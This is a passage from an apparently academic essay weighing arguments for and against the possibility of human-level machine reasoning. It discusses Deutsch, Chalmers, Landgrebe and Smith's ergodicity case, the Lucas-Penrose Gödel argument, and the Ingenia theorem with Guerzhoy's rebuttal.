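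Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a physical counterpart, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It says that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if some program makes each result as probable for the computer as for the system in any experiment that uses only their inputs and outputs. Operating by finite means requires that each step changes only a finite part of the machine, depends only on a finite part, and follows a rule that somebody could write down in full.

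An ordinary digital computer does not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical system varies continuously, so it has infinitely more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. This was one reason Deutsch described a quantum computer in the same paper. He argued that, given what physicists know about the interactions in nature, such a computer could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It would do certain tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but could not compute any function on whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.

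Reasoning does not require a perfect simulation of a brain, however. Turing (1950) considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He compared the nervous system with the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of the time, whose answers vary slightly. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller ones for the rest, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine that reasons has to give a good answer, but it need not match the wording a particular brain would have produced on a given occasion.

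Deutsch presents the principle not as a theorem but as an empirical claim, with the same status as the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, since nobody can try every possible program, but a well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would. He sees nothing illogical in a physical device that solves the halting problem, although physics seems not to allow one. Quanta Magazine (2015) described a modified principle that allows the simulation to be approximate but requires it to be efficient, and reported that nobody had derived this version from the laws of physics. One difficulty is that physicists cannot yet combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so it is unclear whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. This gap would matter for brains only if thinking depended on quantum gravity, which would be surprising.

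Chalmers turns the idea of simulation into an argument about the future:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters or a decision not to go ahead, among other things, might prevent it. His "emulation" only has to copy the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, which is a looser standard than Rapaport's.

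Only the second premise mentions time, and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle does not support its claim about timing. Chalmers bases that claim on the general progress of neuroscience and computing. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He based these estimates on his reading of the field's history, which includes many failed optimistic predictions.

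Without the claim about time, the simulation argument shows at most that some possible program would reason at human level. That is enough to contradict the claim that no computer could ever do so. But the argument gives no way to find the program and no estimate of how much computation it would need, and the program need not resemble a language model.

### Whether simulating is doing

Searle objects to Chalmers's third premise. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle thinks that a simulation of a brain similarly wouldn't understand anything, even though it would produce the right outputs. The philosopher Ned Block has also argued that a system could copy human behaviour without being intelligent.

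Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what the real thing produces. A program that simulates a storm cannot produce water, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds. Rapaport's example is a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach, which really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. The products of reasoning, such as proofs and diagnoses, are more like music than like rain. If a simulated brain wrote out a valid proof, a mathematician could check it and use it like any other.

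In reply, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, including how a system would behave in situations that never come up. This matches the performance standard for human-level reasoning. Searle may still be right that a simulated brain would understand nothing, and that would matter a great deal in deciding whether it had a mind. But it would matter for performance only if the lack of understanding eventually made the system fail, as Bender and Koller predicted for their octopus. A faithful simulation would respond to a bear attack as the brain would, so Searle's objection gives no reason to expect it to fail.

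### A search that found reasoning

Evolution produced people, and no understanding went into the process. This is an obvious difficulty for Deutsch's later view that nobody can program a machine to create explanations until somebody understands how people do it. One nineteenth-century critic thought it absurd that, in Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Rapaport reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers this an accurate description of the theory and applies the same idea to computers, which do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

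Chalmers's evolutionary argument has two premises: that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and that if evolution could do this, people can do it too before long. The second premise is plausible because engineers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead. Turing made a similar comparison in 1950. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be quicker than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. He admitted that he had "no very convincing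 arguments of a positive nature" for his view.

Training a neural network resembles evolution in that developers specify how to score the network, not how it should reason. But natural selection worked on bodies in a physical world over hundreds of millions of years, while training a language model adjusts parameters to fit text and rewards. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the idea that reasoning can arise without anyone designing it, but leaves open whether training a language model can produce it.

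### What our own existence says about difficulty

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identify a flaw in using evolution to judge how hard human-level AI is to build. They compare two hypotheses. On one, intelligence is fairly easy to evolve and appears on most planets that have life. On the other, it takes such extraordinary luck that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because nobody exists to observe the planets where it did not.

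Any evolved observer will find that it evolved, whether its evolution was likely or lucky. Under Bayes's rule, the observation "we evolved" therefore has a probability of 1 for such an observer on both hypotheses and favours neither. Someone who gave the lucky hypothesis a probability of 0.50 beforehand should still give it 0.50 afterwards. Similarly, if a lottery's organisers interview only winners, an interview shows that winning is possible but not that the odds were good.

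Not everyone accepts this calculation. Some philosophers adopt the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis implies a million times as many observers as another, the rule multiplies the odds in its favour by a million. It therefore strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, even before any evidence from the evolutionary record is considered. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find that objectionable. Without the rule, one has to examine the evolutionary record, including when the main steps occurred and which abilities evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these details rule out many particular ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general hypothesis that it is. So evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level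 AI is feasible.

They also estimated what it would cost to repeat evolution on a computer. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup>, and allowing for other animals raises the total to about 10<sup>25</sup>. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Running a billion years of this in one year would therefore take

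$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Depending on how detailed the neurons have to be, Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote could do 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry of cells or the immune system, but the authors could not say whether this would save 5 powers of ten or 25.

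The selection effect weakens claims about difficulty but does not affect the claim about possibility. Even if only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produced a reasoner, reasoning would be possible in principle. Difficulty for evolution may also be a poor guide to difficulty for engineers, who can examine working brains and train machines on what people have written, whereas natural selection had no finished example to copy.

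### Whether a program needs a defined goal

The philosopher Tim Crane argues that no computer program can produce general intelligence, which would rule out reaching it by either simulation or search. *Kann KI denken?*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, describes his debate with Simon Rippon at the Central European University in January 2026. Crane argued that a program always needs a defined goal, and that general intelligence has none because its distinguishing feature is that it does not reduce to any single task. Rippon replied that developers now train such systems on feedback instead of programming them step by step, and that people can recognise intelligent behaviour without an exact definition of it.

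Crane could answer that feedback is a defined goal too, since a system trained by reward is trained to get a high score and somebody has to decide what earns it. That seems right, but his conclusion still does not follow, because a system can end up with abilities that the goal used to shape it does not describe. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced brains that can do geometry. If a general ability helps with many narrow tasks, a process that scores only those tasks can still favour the general ability.

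Turing responded in 1950 to a similar argument, that a person cannot be a machine because nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every situation (a traffic light might show red and green together). He agreed that there are no such rules of conduct, but distinguished them from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that govern a person's body. A system can obey complete laws of behaviour even if no set of rules tells it what to do in every situation.

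Crane also warned against judging by behaviour alone and stressed how machines differ from human thinkers. Rippon answered that much of human intelligence is unconscious as well. This part of their dispute is about what deserves to be called thinking, and one can make a claim about how well machines perform without settling it.

### Landgrebe and Smith on models nobody can obtain

The most developed case against the simulation version accepts that the brain is physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an October 2026 paper that restates the thesis of their book, call their position a version of strict materialism. They do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They claim that nobody can come to know them well enough. Their argument runs roughly like this:

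1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that makes up human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. People can still make partial models of it, and Landgrebe and Smith count language models among these because the models capture mostly correct syntax. But they hold that no one can model the behaviour of the whole system, and that faster hardware would not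 help.

### Ergodicity and the gamble

The formal part of their case concerns *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one example for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic because about half the tosses come up heads, whether one person makes a million tosses or a million people make one each. If half the people instead have a coin with two heads and the other half have a coin with two tails, the process is non-ergodic, because half the tosses across the population still come up heads but each person's tosses are all heads or all tails.

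The exact definition starts with a rule *T* that moves a system forward one step and leaves the overall probabilities of its states unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that *T* maps exactly onto itself in this sense has a probability of either 0 or 1, so that the system does not divide into separate regions that it can never leave. For such a system, a theorem that George Birkhoff proved in 1931 implies that for almost every starting state *x* and any quantity *f* with a finite average,

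$$\frac{f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T^2x) + \dots + f(T^{n-1}x)}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; E[f] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

The left side is the average of *f* along one path through time, and the right side is its average over all possible states.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this equality with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is

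$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who goes on for a long time will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%.

Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence. A few enormous winners account for nearly all the average.

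Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the way developers estimate error. A learner's average error on *n* examples is

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> measures how far the learner's answer to example *i* is from the correct one. This average is a good guide to future error if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so that the cases a machine meets in use will always come from a different distribution. A low error in training and testing then guarantees nothing about performance later.

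### Their objections to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections to the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. First, they say the principle is a conjecture about physics that modern physics does not support, because physicists have adequate models mostly for artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, they say the argument assumes that someone already has the equations for a brain and its exact initial state. That would mean specifying roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

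Deutsch would agree with part of the first objection, since he presents the principle as empirical. Incomplete models are a reason not to be certain of the principle, but they are not evidence of a physical process that no computer could simulate.

The objection about initial conditions is convincing against proposals to build a reasoning machine by copying a brain particle by particle. It does not conflict with the conclusion that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this, writing that in-principle simulability is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". Their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence therefore depends on there being no other way to get such a program.

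The last objection also applies to a human brain, which follows a single path and can predict an open environment only patchily. If a simulated brain did no better, it would still reason as well as a person.

### Whether a reasoning machine has to model a brain

In a 2023 review of the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport disputes their assumption that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He argues that a machine could reach the human range by other means. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder can be long enough, when somebody might build a rocket.

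Rapaport also questions the book's standard of adequacy. The book holds that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, so a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would meet the human standard. Rapaport argues that any reasoner has to work with a partial model of the world, because it would never finish taking account of everything. He adds that people have built steam engines and computers, which the book gives as examples of complex systems, without being able to analyse them completely.

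Landgrebe and Smith could reply that conversation and practical life need much more than driving. In their book, they treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, although he thought it understood nothing. Landgrebe and Smith chose conversation as their example, so later systems' success at it counts against the book's estimate of what partial models can do.

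### Losing the guarantee and losing the ability

A statistical guarantee gives conditions under which a learner *will* do well. When those conditions fail, the learner may still do well, but the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose two learners practise adding three-digit numbers and are then tested on five-digit ones. The guarantee covers neither learner, because none of the test problems could have come up in practice. A learner that memorised sums will fail, but one that learned to add column by column and carry will succeed. Which of these a learner picks up depends on its inductive bias.

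Non-ergodic processes can also be highly predictable. In the example of the two-headed and two-tailed coins, a learner that uses a coin's history can predict every toss after the first, while one that knows only the overall average is right half the time. The gamble is non-ergodic too, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That is reasonable, but it means that non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model. The argument therefore depends on the other features of complex systems, and the 2026 paper has no theorem showing that they rule out an adequate model.

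Rapaport found the same gap in the book. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert that no mathematical method for modelling complex systems could exist, but their evidence shows only that nobody currently knows one. They often write of "existing" or "known" mathematics. To rule out future mathematics, they cite the opinions of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that a textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems calls those systems "algorithmic".

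On the Manchester computer, Turing ran a small program that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried. The example shows that a process can be a computation even if observers fail to find a model of it. But it also helps Landgrebe and Smith, since it shows that a program can exist and still be impossible in practice to recover from data. Whether human reasoning is as hard to recover is an empirical question, but this seems unlikely, given that children pick up a good deal of it from other people's behaviour.

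### Whether the argument would also rule out brains

People also learn from limited experience in the same shifting, non-ergodic world. If the lack of a fixed distribution made general reasoning impossible to learn, children could not learn it either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that children can. They write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence.

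Something in brains copes with non-ergodic surroundings, and as materialists Landgrebe and Smith have to regard it as physical. Rapaport asks whether they are relying on some mysterious, vital ability that machines cannot have. They could better reply that a brain does not need to be given a model because it is itself a complex system, whereas a computer can do nothing without a model.

The best reply to this is the evolutionary version of the argument. Natural selection produced brains by trial and selection, without a model of reasoning. Training similarly produces a network that nobody specified in detail, which Landgrebe and Smith call a "huge implicit" model. They can still argue that evolution found a complex physical system, while training finds only an algorithm. But they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable, so they need a reason why no search over algorithms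 could find one that copes as well as a brain. Non-ergodicity is not such a reason, because brains evolved and learn under non-ergodic conditions too.

### Their concession and their prediction

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, but they do not treat the failings of current systems as proof. They cite audits that found serious faults in well-known tests of language models, and conclude that these faults weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but are not an argument that it is impossible. A faulty test, they write, does not show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent.

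They also predict that if examiners keep renewing their tests with material held out of training, the results will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any conversation of a few sentences is a new sequence, and language models manage many such conversations. The prediction is presumably about new *kinds* of problem. Even then, it is somewhat at odds with their remark elsewhere that models still show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests designed to resist contamination.

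On the more generous reading, the prediction is useful because it could turn out wrong. If machines kept failing at new kinds of problem, that would mainly be evidence against learning from data, since other designs would remain untested. If they regularly succeeded under proper checks, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain how a partial model did what they said required an adequate one.

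## Mathematical arguments that machines must fall short

Landgrebe and Smith call their case mathematical, but it depends on an empirical claim about which models people can obtain. Other arguments for impossibility start from theorems. Rapaport thinks only this kind of argument could succeed, but no such argument has won general acceptance.

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable establishes a limit on what programs can do. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

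This proof works because "stops" has an exact meaning, which "thinking" lacks. Rapaport points out that mathematicians cannot prove an informal notion uncomputable. They must first replace it, or part of it, with an exact stand-in, and the proof then applies only to the stand-in. Most of the problems with the arguments below come from this replacement.

### The Gödel argument

The best-known argument that machines must fall short concerns people's ability to do mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The modern form of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is some statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute.

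Rapaport gives an informal version of the proof. Let G be the sentence "G is unprovable", and suppose the system proves only truths. If G were false, G would be provable and therefore true, which is a contradiction. So G is true, which means the system cannot prove it. Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence out of ordinary statements about whole numbers.

The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against machine minds in 1961:

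1. A computer that proves theorems is a concrete version of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. A human mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot.
5. The same holds for any other computer, so no computer is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding G(F) to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence and Lucas can repeat the argument.

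The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. By a further theorem of Gödel's, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So the mathematician can outdo the machine only if she knows that F is consistent.

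Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But the argument works only if F captures everything she would ever accept as a proof. Such a system would presumably be enormous and look nothing like a textbook, and she couldn't tell by inspection whether it was consistent. Her certainty wouldn't settle the matter either. In 1893, Gottlob Frege published a system whose axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

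It is also doubtful that people are consistent. In a 1951 passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing said that mathematicians make some mistakes, and he thought this danger inseparable from their ability to sometimes find an entirely new method. Gödel's theorem does not limit a reasoner who sometimes contradicts herself, and a machine that reasons at human level could make mistakes too.

### Penrose's version

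Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a new version, meant to work even if the mathematician cannot inspect F. In rough outline, she supposes that F captures all her mathematical reasoning. She trusts that reasoning, so she concludes that F proves only truths. She extends this trust to F′, the system of everything that follows from F together with her supposition, and concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion by reasoning from the supposition, so F′ can prove it too, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Penrose infers that no system F captures all her mathematical reasoning.

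Chalmers replied in a 1995 review that Penrose was wrong to reject the supposition about F. He argued that a contradiction follows from the claim that a reasoner knows its own reasoning to be sound, even without supposing that the reasoner is a computer. In his view, people may reason soundly, but they cannot know that they do in the way the argument needs. The logician Solomon Feferman also reviewed the book and corrected several of Penrose's statements about logic. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that the Gödel argument did not strengthen that view. According to Rapaport, most logicians think that Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

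It also seems odd to treat a Gödel sentence as a defect peculiar to machines. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley put to Lucas the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas cannot without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that Lucas reasons less well than other people. Similarly, one computer can prove things about another's Gödel sentence that the other cannot.

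Even if a version of the argument were sound, it would be unclear whether it showed that machines cannot perform at a human level in reasoning. A machine could conceivably prove every theorem that mathematicians have ever published and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. It would lack an ability that people had, but hardly any human problem requires that ability.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, makes a different argument about mathematics, using an example closer to everyday thought. He considers how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change when one corner is sliced off a solid with flat faces. On a cube, the cut removes one corner and creates three, so 8 corners become 10, 12 edges become 15, and 6 faces become 7. Many people work this out by picturing the cut. Sloman claims that digital computers cannot replicate such ancient forms of spatial reasoning.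 Rapaport answers that they don't have to, because AI needs only a computable way to reach the same results. That reply is enough by the performance standard. In any case, Sloman's argument is a challenge to programmers rather than a proof that machines must fall short.

### Whether anyone could certify a reasoning machine

Some theorems about self-reference do limit what people can know about machines. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Using an argument in the style of Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, he concludes that no computable procedure can approve every system that has general intelligence and no system that lacks it.

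This result limits how such machines can be certified but leaves open whether they can be built. It rules out a single test that gives the right verdict on all possible programs, but examiners can still gather strong evidence about one program, which is all they ever do with people. Majumdar also argues that small shifts in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's general competence. People also lose competence in unfamiliar surroundings, as he acknowledges when he says that human ability reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This is partly why he rejects "human-level" as a definition. His objection is fair if someone wants a theorem, but a rough standard can still be useful for comparing performance.

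### The Ingenia theorem

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* grants that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists. It argues, through its Ingenia theorem, that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. The theorem is named after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and a free choice of learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

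The exact stand-in for human behaviour is a probability distribution 𝒟. Each draw from 𝒟 gives a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situations, *n*, measures their complexity. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is this: given a size limit *K* and a way of drawing samples from 𝒟, find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), meets this condition:

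$$P\big(A(s)\text{ is in }B_s\big) \;\ge\; c + \epsilon(n), \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}$$

The left side is how often the algorithm behaves in a human-like way when the situations come from 𝒟, and *c* is how often a random guess would do so. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in each situation, so that guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are 10,000 bits long and ε(*n*) is 1/*n*, the algorithm needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time, and Ingenia's method needs to produce such an algorithm only occasionally. A proof that even this is out of reach would be far stronger than a proof that ruled out only perfect imitation.

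### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof works by connecting AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. Someone can draw samples that consist of an *n*-bit string *x* and a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. There is a size limit *k*, and a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program *M* of size at most *k* predicts every label,

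$$\Pr\left[M(x) = y\right] = 1$$

or every program of size at most *k* does essentially no better than tossing a coin,

$$\Pr\left[M(x) = y\right] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$$

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and δ is 0.5, the margin over one half is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>. The task is to say which case holds.

The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a huge range of others, in scheduling, packing and logic, for which nobody has ever found one. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. ("Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

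The proof of the Ingenia theorem then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run the learning method with *K* set to *k*, and test the resulting algorithm on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
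4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly produce something measurably better than guessing in one of these runs. If no program of that size beats guessing, the method cannot produce one.
5. The best algorithm's score therefore reveals which case holds, and every step was fast. That would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, so the learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that attempts to scale up learning to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources, and that any system engineers produce in the near future will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They argue that building the abilities piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly learn each piece and join the pieces together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

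Van Rooij went further in a press release that appears in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, calling human-level AI "impossible" without qualification. But the theorem concerns finding a program from samples of behaviour. It would not rule out getting the program in some other way, such as by copying a brain.

### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof, where the symbol 𝒟 changes meaning. *Reclaiming AI* introduces 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof 𝒟 can be *any* distribution that a fast program can sample from. The contradiction depends on feeding the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance into the learning method. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those strings, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

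If we define AI-by-Learning as the problem of learning from every such distribution, the proof works, but the problem no longer has anything special to do with people. The theorem would show only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which has been known since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. Cryptographic hash functions are an example. They scramble a message into a short code that a program can compute quickly, but seeing a million messages with their codes doesn't help anyone predict the code for the next message. A learner that can't predict these codes might still be good at conversation.

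Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves mostly obey the rules, and their writing is mostly grammatical. Van Rooij and her colleagues consider it significant that a fast program can sample from 𝒟, their distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since it allows distributions in which people usually utter gibberish.

To show the problem, Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a convolutional network learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics is the same if 𝒟 stands for photographs and labels instead of situations and behaviours, so the proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. A defender could answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem. But this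 answer doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's simpler task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. That rule is easy to learn however many pixels the image has.

### Worst cases and actual cases

The underlying mistake is to infer the difficulty of one problem from that of the hardest problem in its class. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every list. But if each condition mentions at most two variables, a fast method exists, however many conditions there are. For example, "A or B" and "not A or B" together imply that B is true.

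*Reclaiming AI* presents its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of real engineering, because Ingenia's conditions are better than any real engineer's. Guerzhoy agrees that perfect data make the problem easier. But handling an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

He does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour might be intractable to learn, and he accepts that someone could in principle prove it. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, a difficulty Rapaport raised about thinking in general. It would also have to deal with learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour.

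Another way to repair the argument would be to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn and that matters for reasoning, but nobody has yet identified one. Being hard to learn isn't enough. For example, people can encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a random key that they use once and keep secret. No learner could predict the encrypted messages without the key, but neither could another person, so the failure wouldn't show that a machine reasons less well than people do.

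Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. *Reclaiming AI* also says that existing systems fail to meet even its own low standard, which is doubtful for a separate reason. Hardly any random string of bits is a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly to one message in a hundred would already be far above chance. The paper's defenders can rightly say that the standard concerns performance as situations grow without limit, so no finite set of good replies could show that a system meets it. But no finite set of errors could show that a system fails it either, and the situations that people face have a limited length.

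In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without answering Guerzhoy or mentioning him. They write that "sooner will the sun die out" than anyone will create such a system through machine learning. The closest thing to a reply is a footnote in the preprint, according to which AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and the theorem covers only performance across all domains. This restriction does not deal with ImageNet, because the definition of AI-by-Learning does not distinguish general abilities from narrow ones. If the proof applies to general abilities, it must also apply to narrow ones.

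### What a network can represent

We learn little about any particular learning method from a theorem about every possible one. Mathematicians have learned more by studying specific designs. Their results concern what a network can *represent*, meaning what it could compute with perfectly chosen parameters.

In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the famous universal approximation theorem: a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. In 2020, Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with inputs of a fixed length. So if some part of human reasoning amounts to a continuous function on a bounded region, it is wrong to object that networks can't represent it.

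The theorem guarantees less than people often assume. "Wide enough" can mean impossibly wide. A crude way to approximate a function is to divide its inputs into small cells and store one value for each cell. If the range of each input is divided into ten, a function of one input takes ten values, and a function of 100 inputs takes 10<sup>100</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Structured functions need far fewer parameters, but the theorem does not identify those functions. It also does not guarantee accuracy on inputs outside the region, or that training will find the right parameters. Nor is the ability to represent a function evidence of reasoning, since a lookup table can represent any finite set of answers.

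### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. This makes it fast to train but limits how many steps can depend on one another. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers whether its input was ten words long or a thousand.

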